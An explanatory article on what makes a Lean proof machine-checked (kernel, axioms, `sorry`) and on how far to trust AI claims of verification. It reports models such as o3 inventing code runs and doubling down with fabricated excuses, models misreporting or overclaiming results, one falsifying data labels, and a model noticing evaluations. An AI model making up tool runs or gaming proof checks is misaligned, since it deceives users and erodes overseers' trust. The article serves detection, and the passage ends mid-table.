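# AI claims of formal verification: when to trust them, and how to check that a proof was machine-checked

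## What it takes for a proof to be machine-checked

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language strict enough for a machine to check every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them for proofs that are too long or fragile for referees to check with confidence, and software engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification. AI developers also use them, especially Lean. In the lecture *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, counted three AI systems that had reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs, all written in Lean.

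AI systems now often say they verified an answer in Lean, and the user usually sees little beyond that claim. To judge it, the user needs to know what a checked proof consists of. A very small theorem is enough to show most of this.

### One theorem, from source text to kernel

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, contains this line:

```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
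```

The keyword is followed by a name, `easy`. The formal statement, which is the theorem written in the proof assistant's language, comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is a single word, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

Lean cannot check this line as it stands, because people leave things out when they write. The line does not specify whether 2 is a natural number or a real number, or which of Lean's many additions the plus sign denotes. The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what people write into complete expressions of a much simpler core language, fills these gaps. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter describes the order of events: a parser turns characters into a syntax tree, macros replace convenient notation with more basic notation, and elaboration produces the core expression.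 For the statement of `easy` the result looks roughly like this, with the numerals abbreviated:

```
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 2 2) 4
```

Every choice is now explicit, including the type `Nat` of natural numbers and which addition to use on it. The proof becomes `@rfl Nat (2 + 2)`. An expression like this is a proof term, a complete record of the argument.

In Lean every expression has a type, and a mathematical statement is itself a type. A proof of the statement is any expression that has this type, so to check a proof is to check a type, which is mechanical work. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a finished proof, does this work. It finds that `@rfl Nat (2 + 2)` has the type 2 + 2 = 2 + 2. The theorem calls for 2 + 2 = 4, so the kernel must establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same by computation. Lean builds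 the natural numbers from zero with a successor operation, succ, and defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + succ m = succ (n + m). Worked by hand, the computation is

2 + 2 = succ (2 + 1) = succ (succ (2 + 0)) = succ (succ 2) = 4.

The two types agree, so the kernel accepts the term. If the author had typed 5 instead of 4, the elaborator would have failed to build a term. If someone had bypassed the elaborator and given the kernel the original term as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would have rejected it.

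Few people write long proofs directly as terms. They use tactics, which are programs that build proof terms. The tactic `simp`, for instance, searches through known simplification rules. A tactic may contain bugs, but the kernel still checks the term it produces, so, as the manual's introduction explains, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole. The kernel can stay small in large part because it does no searching and never has to guess a missing piece of a term.

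### Axioms, and what happens with `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean records which axioms each theorem uses, whether directly or through other theorems, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. For `easy` it prints:

```
'easy' does not depend on any axioms
```

When Roberts (2024) asked the Lean community about this message in *What does "no axioms" really mean?*, Floris van Doorn replied that such a theorem depends only on the rules of the type theory. Most serious mathematics also needs axioms. For example, the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference defines a function `nextOdd`, which finds the next odd number and includes a proof that it does so, and the command lists `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` for it. `propext` makes logically equivalent statements equal. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has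 one. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, for example to construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers. These three are the standard axioms of Lean mathematics. Proofs throughout Mathlib, the community library of definitions and theorems that most other Lean work draws on, rely on them, and a reader who finds only these in the list has no cause for concern.

Now suppose the author has no proof and writes this:

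```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`, but it does not stop, and the kernel accepts the theorem. Behind the placeholder is an axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies an object of any type whatever and hence a "proof" of any statement. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's tutorial, uses it to close the goal 2 = 3. In the textbook chapter *Introduction*, the next theorem after `easy` "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way. The axiom list gives the gap away:

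```
'easy' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

A kernel check alone is therefore too weak a test for a proof from an unreliable source. Koomullil (2026) makes this point in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, about a pipeline in which an AI system scores patent claims and Lean checks the reasoning built on the scores. An unreliable proof generator could fill every proof obligation with `sorry` and the kernel would accept them all, so the pipeline also requires that the axiom list contain only Lean's three standard axioms.

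Lean's editor shows a double blue tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the tick appears even when the theorem depends, even indirectly, on a lemma whose proof ends in `sorry`. `#print axioms` checks all of the theorem's dependencies and reveals the `sorry`.

### Why a small kernel is enough

Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to the MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Mathlib held 266,437 theorems at the time. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, which Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* describes as few enough for a person to check by hand.

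The preference for small checkers goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed the proof language Automath in the late 1960s. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small, separate program can check its proofs. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) quotes this definition from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk and distinguishes the proof script from the proof object. The proof script is the file of tactic commands that the author typed, and the proof object is the low-level construction that the script produces. A de Bruijn checker looks only at the proof object, and its programmer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof at all. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) argues that the checker should be small because, if people use one tool to check another, the chain has to end somewhere,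 and it had better end at a simple tool.

Lean and Rocq keep proof objects. Isabelle instead uses the LCF architecture, in which the program performs each step and then discards it, while the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can produce a theorem. This saves a great deal of memory, but, as Paulson concedes, it leaves a sceptic with nothing to check separately, so the sceptic has to trust the kernel.

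In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (published by Oxford University Press in a 1998 collection), Robert Pollack (1997) considers a situation close to the present one. Somebody hands over a few computer files and calls them a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack asks why this should give anyone a reason to believe the theorem.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process, and that a machine-checked proof is closed to that process, so people believe it either blindly or not at all. Pollack agrees that trust comes from a social process but argues that machine-checked proofs can go through one too. He splits the problem into two questions. One of them, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a correct derivation in the stated logic. This is a formal question, so a machine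 can check it. A reader who doubts the result does not have to read the derivation, which may run to many megabytes. She can instead read a simple checker, satisfy herself that it applies the rules of the logic correctly, and run it. Others can do the same with their own checkers, which makes the checking a social process.

The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the formula at the end of the proof means what the person presenting it claimed. No machine can answer this, because the claim is informal. The amount a person has to read to answer it is manageable. According to Pollack, the reader needs the formal statement, any assumptions left open, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, but can skip the thousands of lemmas in between.

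The argument works only if the checker is shorter than what it checks, which was not always the case. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, co-author of the prover NQTHM, that until one particularly large proof, a sceptic would have done better to read every proof NQTHM had checked than to read NQTHM. Pollack also acknowledges that every checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, which nobody can come to trust by reading them through, so trust in machine-checked mathematics rests partly on physics and engineering. He considers this more a philosophical loss than a practical danger. People can run the checker on unrelated machines, and he worries more about a bug in the checking program than a fault in the platform.

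Other mathematical software mostly gives users no such reason to believe its results. A SAT solver takes a formula in true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true; an SMT solver handles formulas that also involve numbers, arrays and similar objects. Computer algebra systems factor polynomials, solve equations and simplify expressions. These tools usually return an answer, such as "unsatisfiable" or a formula for an integral, while the reasoning stays inside a large program. The program's conventions stay hidden too. For example, a computer algebra system will commonly reduce x/x to 1 without noting that x must not be zero. Some of these tools can also produce a certificate, which is data that lets a simple program confirm the answer, but often only if the user asks for one. Pollack's example is Clement Lam's result that no finite projective plane of order 10 exists (such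 a plane would be a certain arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines). Lam's programs, many of them heavily optimised, searched for several thousand hours on a supercomputer, and Lam himself called the result only nearly certain. Pollack objects that a reader has nothing there to understand for herself.

### Five questions behind "formally verified"

A claim that somebody formally verified a result bundles together answers to five questions.

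1. Did the tool run? The speaker may never have started Lean, or may have started it on some other file.

2. Did it accept the whole proof? A file with `sorry` in it compiles with a warning, and a run may have covered one lemma, or an earlier draft.

3. Does the formal statement say what the speaker announces? Freer and Subramanian call the danger specification risk, and list a wrong definition and a forgotten hypothesis among its forms. Their example comes from calculus. Mathlib assigns the derivative the value 0 wherever no derivative exists, so its rule for differentiating a power of x needs no conditions on x. Someone who reads the rule as a claim that the derivative always exists has misread it, and the kernel has no way to object. De Moura expects AI to draft formal statements as well as proofs, and still leaves it to people to read a statement and confirm that it is what they meant.

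4. Which axioms and outside computations does the proof rest on? An author may add any axiom at all. The manual's own illustration adds one that asserts a falsehood and then derives 2 = 5 from it. A subtler case is the tactic `native_decide`, which hands a calculation to compiled code. This can be 10,000 times faster than the same calculation in the kernel, by Freer and Subramanian's figure, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the result to be believable. Lean formerly recorded this reliance under one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. In the newer edition of the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter, `native_decide` creates a separate axiom for each use, so that a reader can see exactly which calculation the proof takes on trust.

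5. Is the checker itself correct? A soundness bug is a defect that makes a checker accept a proof of something false. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second checker for Lean, describes such bugs as rare and notes that they tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, which is also where nobody wrote a test. Its remedy is an independent checker, a separately written program that re-checks the same proofs. Lean now has several, including lean4lean, written in Lean, and nanoda, written in Rust. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them on invalid proofs that they must reject and on valid ones that they must accept. When two checkers disagree, at least one has a bug.

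Someone who has the proof file can answer the questions about gaps, axioms and the checker by running programs, and the question about the statement with a limited amount of reading. The file does not show whether the tool was run on some earlier occasion. For an AI system, the answer to that question depends on how such systems use tools.

### A model's account and a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot start a program by itself. When a developer connects it to Lean, the developer's software gives the model a description of the available tools and checks its output for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format that name a tool and give its input. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model goes on writing. One package that Freer and Subramanian describe, lean-lsp-mcp, connects models to Lean through the Model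 Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It offers tools with names like `build`, `run_code` and `verify`.

Axiom Math's *verify proof* page documents a service that returns a field `okay`, true or false, along with lists of messages. In the example reply, `okay` is false although Lean reported no errors, so the rejection must have come from the service's further tests. These check for `sorry`, for axioms outside the allowed set and for changes to the theorem's statement. If a model summarized this reply as "Lean reported no errors", the summary would be true but would mislead the user.

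A model generates the sentence "I ran Lean and the proof compiled" word by word, like any other sentence, and can do so without having run anything. The same words can follow a successful run, a failed one, a run on a different theorem, or a conversation in which no tool was connected. The surrounding software can keep a log of tool calls and their results. Unlike the model's account, this log is evidence of a run, but a user who sees only the final answer doesn't see it.

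### Why a finished proof needs no pedigree

If the model delivers the proof, its account of the run matters much less, because anyone can install the same versions of Lean and Mathlib and check the file again. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a random search. Freer and Subramanian see this as the reason Lean suits AI, because it doesn't matter how unreliable the search for a proof is as long as a small checker examines the outcome.

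Re-checking a proof is less straightforward in practice than the de Bruijn criterion suggests. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) objected that nobody shares Coq proof objects; people download the source files and compile them. Compiling a Lean file runs its author's tactics, which can do anything a program can do, including damage the system that is supposed to check the proof. The manual's chapter on validating proofs therefore distinguishes honest authors, who make mistakes, from malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious cases. This grouping is justified because, as Freer and Subramanian note, a model can find a workaround that merely compiles even if it doesn't intend to deceive. For the riskiest cases, which include "unaligned AI" in a later edition of the Lean Language Reference, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. It builds the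 proof in isolation, writes it out as an export (plain data that a checker can read without running the author's code) and compares the theorem with a statement that the reader supplied.

If a model reports that Lean accepted its proof but does not provide the file, or that a solver found no counterexample below some bound, the reader has nothing to recheck. The reader can either redo the work or look for evidence that the run took place. Pollack was wary of such evidence. He remarks that someone who tosses the coins herself may believe a proof that relies on random choices, but a written record of the tosses could be faked. He also rejected a 1996 proposal to certify cryptographically that a proof tool had checked a theorem, because he thought a checker should accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it. This is sound advice for anyone who has the proof, but a user who has only the conclusion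 cannot follow it and has to judge how much to trust the model's word or a log.

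## Models that report tool runs that never happened

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which gives detailed evidence that a model can claim to have used tools when it hasn't. Transluce tested o3, a then new OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, with no tools connected. o3 still told users that it had run code, and when they doubted this, it often defended the claim with further details.

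### A prime number and a laptop

One user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and said it had generated it in Python and tested it for primality, but the number was not prime. This is the likely result if no program tested the number, since only about one in 345 numbers with 150 digits is prime. When the user objected, o3 said it had tested a real prime but miscopied it into the chat. The user asked for the real prime, and o3 said it had closed the Python session and could not recover the number.

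There had been no Python session. The model answered each objection by inventing an event that the user could not check, and its last reply removed the only evidence that could have settled the question, the original prime. The user was lucky to have asked for a prime, because anyone can test a number for primality with a short program. If the user had asked for the average result of a long simulation, the false account would have been much harder to detect.

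To see whether this was an isolated case, Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations, some written by people and the rest generated by AI investigator agents, which are language models that play the user and probe for a given behaviour. It then searched them with its tool Docent, which uses a language model to find transcripts that match a plain-language description. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one of these, it said it had done the work on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

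The 71 transcripts show that the behaviour was easy to provoke and took much the same form across conversations. They don't measure how often o3 did this in ordinary use, because the investigators were trying to provoke false claims. Transluce also found the behaviour in o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models, and found it more often in these reasoning models than in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

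Transluce proposed several causes, some of which apply to any language model. Language models in general produce false statements, and human raters may reward answers that sound convincing. Other causes concern how developers train reasoning models. If training rewards a correct final answer and gives no reward for "I cannot do this", a model earns more reward by guessing confidently than by admitting it cannot do the task. A model that practised with a code interpreter during training may also act as though it has one when a user gives it none, and writing as though code had run may help it organise a calculation.

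The remaining suggestion is that o3 reports false tool runs because it can't see its earlier reasoning. It writes out private reasoning before each reply, and OpenAI's software discards this reasoning before the next turn. When a user asks "How did you get that number?", o3 therefore has to produce a likely explanation, which for a large prime is that somebody ran a program.

Transluce did not establish any of these hypotheses by experiment. The difference between OpenAI's reasoning models and its other models fits the training explanations, but the two groups differ in many ways. A proper test would compare training runs that differ only in the reward or only in access to tools, which an outside lab could not do with o3. The discarded-reasoning explanation is easier to test, since anyone with an open model can keep the earlier reasoning in one set of conversations, delete it in another and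 compare the answers.

### Invented runs, misreported results and overclaims

The laptop stories are examples of invented runs, in which the model reports a tool run that never took place. A report can also be false when the tool did run. In a misreported result, the model gives a wrong account of the outcome, for example by announcing that all tests passed when two failed. In an overclaim, the model reports the output correctly but presents it as proof of something it does not prove.

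An overclaim can look innocent when it describes a real tool run with correct output. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39. A model that ran a program to compute those forty values and wrote "I verified by computation that the formula always gives primes" would be wrong, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

A log of tool calls would expose an invented run, because it would have no entry for that run, and a misreported result, because its entry would contradict the model's report. It would not expose an overclaim, in which the model reports the run accurately but concludes too much from it. To catch an overclaim, the reader has to compare what the program computed with what the model concluded.

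### Small tests on open models

Independent researchers can easily test for invented runs if they have a record of the tool calls. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a single-author post on the forum LessWrong, describes 148 experiments on five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and Kimi K2. The author asked the models questions such as what the current weather in Tokyo was, sometimes with tools available and sometimes without. A program then looked for phrases like "I searched" in the answers and compared them with the models' actual tool calls.

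Qwen3 falsely claimed tool use in 16.7% of trials. When the author asked it for the price of Apple shares without giving it any tools, Qwen3 wrote in its reasoning that it needed a tool called `get_stock_price` and wrongly concluded that the tool was available. It then gave a price of $193.67. The final answer didn't mention a tool, so a user who saw only that answer would not have known where the figure came from. Llama 4, given the same question, replied that it could not look up current prices.

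The post's table only partly supports the author's conclusion that Qwen3 failed and that the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed. Llama 4 Scout falsely claimed tool use in 16.7% of trials, as often as Qwen3, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 7.1%. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 made no such claims. Qwen3 stood out on a different test, in which the author told the models never to use the search tool. Qwen3 obeyed 67% of the time, while Kimi K2 and both Llama 4 models always obeyed.

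Even a record with no failures is weak evidence, because each condition had between 6 and 14 trials. A rate of 16.7% is one failure in six trials or two in twelve. A model that invented a run one time in five would get through 14 trials without a failure about 4% of the time, and through six trials about 26% of the time. The author lists the small samples as a limitation, and adds that phrase matching may miss subtler claims and that the experiments covered search tools but not code execution. The post is good evidence that models other than OpenAI's also invent tool use, but it gives little basis for ranking the five models.

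Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, used larger samples and a tighter design but measured something slightly different: how often a model gives a firm answer without checking a fact it could have checked. Each task was a small table with five candidates and a rule for choosing among them. One entry that could change the answer read NOT_SUPPLIED. Bronder told the model that this meant unknown, not false, and that it must not make assumptions. The model could make one tool call to reveal the missing value. Its answer could either name a candidate as established or state that the table did not establish one.

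Bronder ran 256 such prompts twice each on two models on local hardware. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, and Qwen3-32B did so in 469. In 33 of the remaining 43, or 6.4% of its 512 responses, Qwen3 named a candidate as established although nothing in its context supported this. In one of these cases, Qwen3 wrote in its reasoning that the missing entry could change the result, then treated the entry as a "no" anyway.

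Bronder scored the 33 answers for lacking evidence, not for claiming to have used the tool, so none of them counts as an invented run. In a looser review of 34 reasoning traces, however, he found six in which Qwen3 wrote down the likely result of the check and then did not make it. A small change of wording would turn such a trace into a false report of a run. Bronder treats the count of six as qualitative because he did not keep the detailed coding behind it.

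A smaller experiment by Bronder also shows why a correct answer is poor evidence that the model checked. In 64 tasks where the missing entry mattered, Qwen3 gave 21 unsupported answers, and 11 of them happened to be right. A user who looked only at correctness would have assumed that the model had checked those 11. Bronder then had the surrounding software request the missing entry whenever an answer lacked support. This corrected the 10 wrong answers and left the 11 right ones unchanged, but now supported by evidence.

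The contrast between Gemma 4 and Qwen3 shows that a model can be very reliable about calling a tool. It is unclear how far this carries over to other work, because both families of tasks were artificial and the instructions gave the exact location of the missing value. Bronder makes no claim about either model in everyday use.

### Real runs that prove less than the model claims

Giving a model a working tool removes one reason to invent a run but creates more opportunities to overclaim. *From Proof to Program* studies how access to a code interpreter that always works correctly affects a model's mathematical reasoning (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025; in the proceedings of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics).

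Researchers assembled PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python helps but does not suffice. A program might find the minimum of an expression by trying many values, but a solution also has to show that no other value does better. They gave 1,000 of the problems to seven models, each with and without a Python interpreter. GPT-5 judged most of the comparisons. It compared each model's two solutions for errors and counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A separate model, trained to grade mathematical steps, scored the solutions line by line.

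On average, the models reached the correct final answer in 43.3% of problems with the interpreter and 37.8% without it. OpenAI's o4-mini improved most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. But the reasoning tended to get worse. Solutions written with the interpreter left out 48.8% of the reference steps, compared with 46.2% without it, and the average score for individual steps fell from 76.7 to 71.1. Mistakes in arithmetic and algebra became rarer, but unjustified inferences and unsupported assumptions became more common. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this pattern tool-induced myopia, in which the model limits its argument to what the tool can compute and uses a search over examples in place of a proof.

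Results varied considerably between models, which the averages don't show. In the head-to-head comparison, the judge preferred GPT-4.1-mini's solutions without the interpreter 58.6% of the time, which is the basis for the abstract's statement that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". But the judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter 58.6% of the time, and slightly preferred o4-mini's with it too. The claim that tools make reasoning worse therefore holds for five of the seven models on this measure. Missing steps rose for all seven, though often by only a point or two, and this measure can also penalize a valid solution for differing from the reference.

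The researchers also read up to ten solutions per model that had a correct final answer but looked suspicious on the automatic measures, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because they picked the most suspicious solutions, this figure is better evidence of how well the measures work than of how common the fault is. Phrases such as "systematic checks show" often revealed the fault in the weaker models' solutions. GPT-5 tended to replace a derivation with the output of its code without saying so, which makes the gap harder to spot.

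Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically raised its score in the head-to-head comparison from 45.6% to 52.7%, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the head-to-head score to 58.2% without this loss of accuracy, although the scores for individual steps remained below those of the model without tools.

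An AI's mathematical claim can come with a correct answer and a genuine log and still lack a proof. The PyMath models are now old by the standards of the field, and newer ones may leave out less. But the incentive to skip the proof comes from the task itself, since running a program over many cases is usually easier than finding an argument that covers all of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

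When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. Several of the 2026 cards include tests directly relevant to false reports of tool use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a coding deception test, which counts misleading statements in the model's final message after a programming task. These include false reports of completed actions, of access to tools and of verification, so the resulting figure combines invented runs with misreported results. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such statements four times as often. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage it. It therefore does not expect the rates to match ordinary use.

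The other test gives the model a question that normally requires a web search while the search tool is broken. The model fails if its final message does not say that the tool was broken, even if it never claims to have searched. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of cases and Astra in 1.6%. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported a tenfold difference. The later figures show an almost fiftyfold difference, but OpenAI had slightly revised the test in the meantime, so the finding that Astra fails less often is more trustworthy than the size of the difference.

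The improvement looks smaller in a test that is closer to normal work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that employees had given its coding agent, had each model regenerate the next turn in a simulated environment, and used an automatic monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised low-severity flags on 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra, a reduction of 30%. These flags cover many behaviours besides false reports, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples of the milder ones, and deception was among the categories that declined.

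Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for part of this problem. According to the press report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the term covers a model that makes up the contents of a file or pretends to have a tool that it lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for prompts that ask for something the model can't do. Mythos Preview avoided hallucination in 84.8% of them, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the notes, the earlier models frequently wrote out a complete tool call followed by a made-up result. A user who saw this in the chat could easily mistake it for a log of a real tool run.

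Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also includes a separate case study on misrepresented tool results. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but rates its overall alignment below that of Anthropic's more capable models.

In all these cases, the company that sells the model designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card contains "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items. Their complaint was about that benchmark, not the tests of deception, but it shows how much readers of these cards must take on trust.

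The Astra card includes a result from an outside organisation, Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo's testing lasted three days, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that this might be an evaluation. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo names, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

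### Do newer models with real tools fabricate less?

Defenders of current systems can object that the o3 findings describe an old model in an artificial situation, and the evidence so far supports much of this objection. Transluce tested a pre-release version without tools, but people who want a proof checked today typically use a model that can run Lean or Python. Astra did far better than its predecessor on both of OpenAI's deception tests, Mythos Preview did far better than the two Opus models, and Gemma 4 used its tool every time Bronder gave it a reason to.

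Progress has been uneven, though. Opus 4.6 did worse on Anthropic's test than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so a newer version number does not guarantee that a model is more honest about its tools. Models on sale at the same time also improve by different amounts. In OpenAI's coding test, GPT-6 Sol made nearly eight times fewer misleading statements than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna made a little over three times fewer than its own predecessor.

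Models can also invent tool output when they have working tools. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page last updated in June 2026, collects reports of this from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In one report, the software had cancelled some of a batch of simultaneous tool calls, so the results looked empty. The model made up results for them, along with an instruction that the user had never given. These reports can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because users who had no trouble don't write them, but they suggest that the risk is higher when results are interrupted or empty. A long Lean build that times out would put a model in much the same position.

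A model that misreports one check in a hundred is probably acceptable to someone who asks it about a single lemma. But an agent that makes 200 checks during a long proof would misreport two on average, and one false report may be enough to invalidate the proof. Overclaims can also become more common as models use their tools more. In the PyMath study, the gap in reasoning quality generally widened with the number of tool calls.

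### Why it does not help much to ask

If a user doubts a claim and asks the model whether it really ran the tool, the answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is generated text like the claim itself. If the tool calls are still in the model's context, it may well answer correctly, but then the software has a record that the user could read directly. If there was no call, or if the software has removed the earlier reasoning, the model has to infer what it probably did, and its earlier statement that it ran the code is part of the evidence it has.

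The value of a "yes" depends on how often a model would also say yes after inventing the run. Suppose a user thinks it 90% likely that the run took place, and the model always confirms a real run and confirms an invented one 80% of the time. A "yes" then raises the user's estimate to just under 92%. If the model confirmed only 10% of its inventions, the estimate would rise to almost 99%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the known cases give little reason to assume the lower rate. When questioned about its prime, o3 blamed a copying error and said it had closed the Python session. Astra rarely falsified labels in Apollo's task, but after doing so it sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction when Apollo asked follow-up questions.

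Bronder's experiments suggest why a further question may change so little. He took the 33 conversations in which Qwen3 had given an unsupported answer and continued each from the same point with different messages. Qwen3 withdrew its answer in all 33 when the next message supplied evidence against it, but in none when the message had the same format and length and contained no information. Bronder did not ask the model whether it had checked, so this is only indirect evidence about such questions, but a user who asks "Are you sure?" also gives the model another turn without new evidence.

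An admission is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes give way to a user who sounds displeased, and one that did run the code may apologise for having made it up. Reading the model's reasoning is only of limited help. Qwen3's false belief in a stock-price tool appeared in its reasoning as if it were the result of a check. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information.

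Researchers are trying to make it more useful to ask a model whether it really ran a tool. Anthropic compared several ways of getting honest answers from models that make statements they believe to be false, and found that prompts encouraging honesty and further training on examples that discourage deception worked best. Its researchers treat a reliable "truth serum" as hypothetical. For now, a user learns more by asking for the log, or for the exact program and its complete output, which she can reproduce herself.

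## Logs, signed receipts and cryptographic evidence that a tool ran

If a model reports that Lean accepted its proof but the user cannot get the proof file, several kinds of record could still support the claim. They differ mainly in who would have to lie or make a mistake for the record to be false.

### Who could have faked the record

Output that the model pastes into its answer is the weakest evidence that a tool ran, because the model can invent it. Lean's messages are easy to imitate because they are short and follow fixed formats. A successful check is especially easy to imitate, because Lean often prints nothing when it finds no problem.

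A log kept by the surrounding software is better evidence than the model's own claim, because the software writes an entry only when it starts a tool. The log can still be wrong if the software has a fault or its operator is dishonest. Coding agents can also usually write files and run commands, so an agent could edit a log in its working directory.

The remedy is to store the log where the model cannot write, and to make later changes visible. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that writes a receipt for every tool call, with separate fields for whether the tool executed and whether it succeeded. Those fields would help with cancelled calls like those Claude Code users reported. The software then puts the receipts into a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of each receipt, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is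 left. Anyone who saved that last hash can later detect a change to any receipt it covers, and about twenty hashes are enough to show that a receipt is among a million. The tree cannot reveal a run that the software never recorded.

A user who receives a copy of a log also needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, and a signature lets them check. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a system in which the software around the model signs a receipt for each call with a secret key before passing the output to the model. The model doesn't have access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. If it cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the software can flag the claim immediately.

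This design needs some changes before it suits a Lean check. The receipt contains a hash of the tool's input parameters. If the only parameter is a file name such as `Proof.lean`, the hash is the same whatever the file contains, so a receipt for one proof would fit another. The signature also doesn't cover the run's duration, so someone could change 150 milliseconds to three hours and the receipt would still pass. And the same key signs and checks receipts, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. That may be acceptable inside one company, but it is no use for convincing an outsider. *Epistemic Guard* instead uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can make.

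*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that two of the four vendors it covers sign parts of their models' output. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, and Google attaches signatures to Gemini 3's reasoning and tool calls. These signatures let the company recognise its own model's output when a developer sends it back, but they don't let third parties verify where the output came from. A signed tool call is also only a request, so it doesn't show that the developer's software ran the tool.

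Even with a public-key signature, the user must trust whoever holds the key, because a dishonest operator can sign a false receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that the party receiving an agent's request attest to the receipt. *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that whoever runs an agent's machine controls everything the agent appears to do. It uses Web Proofs, which are cryptographic evidence of what a website sent over an encrypted connection. If an online service such as Axiom Math's had checked a Lean proof, a Web Proof could show what the service replied. The user would then have to trust the service, but not the model's operator.

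A neutral party can run the check on its own machine from the original files. This is stronger evidence than any receipt from the operator, provided the neutral party knows exactly what to run.

### A record of one Lean check

Suppose the file `Easy.lean` imports Mathlib, contains the theorem `easy` (2 + 2 = 4) and ends with the command `#print axioms easy`. An adequate record of the check could look like this (the values are invented and shortened).

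| Field | Value | False claim that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the input files | SHA-256 `9c41…e07a` | "Lean accepted this file", when Lean ran on another file or an earlier draft |
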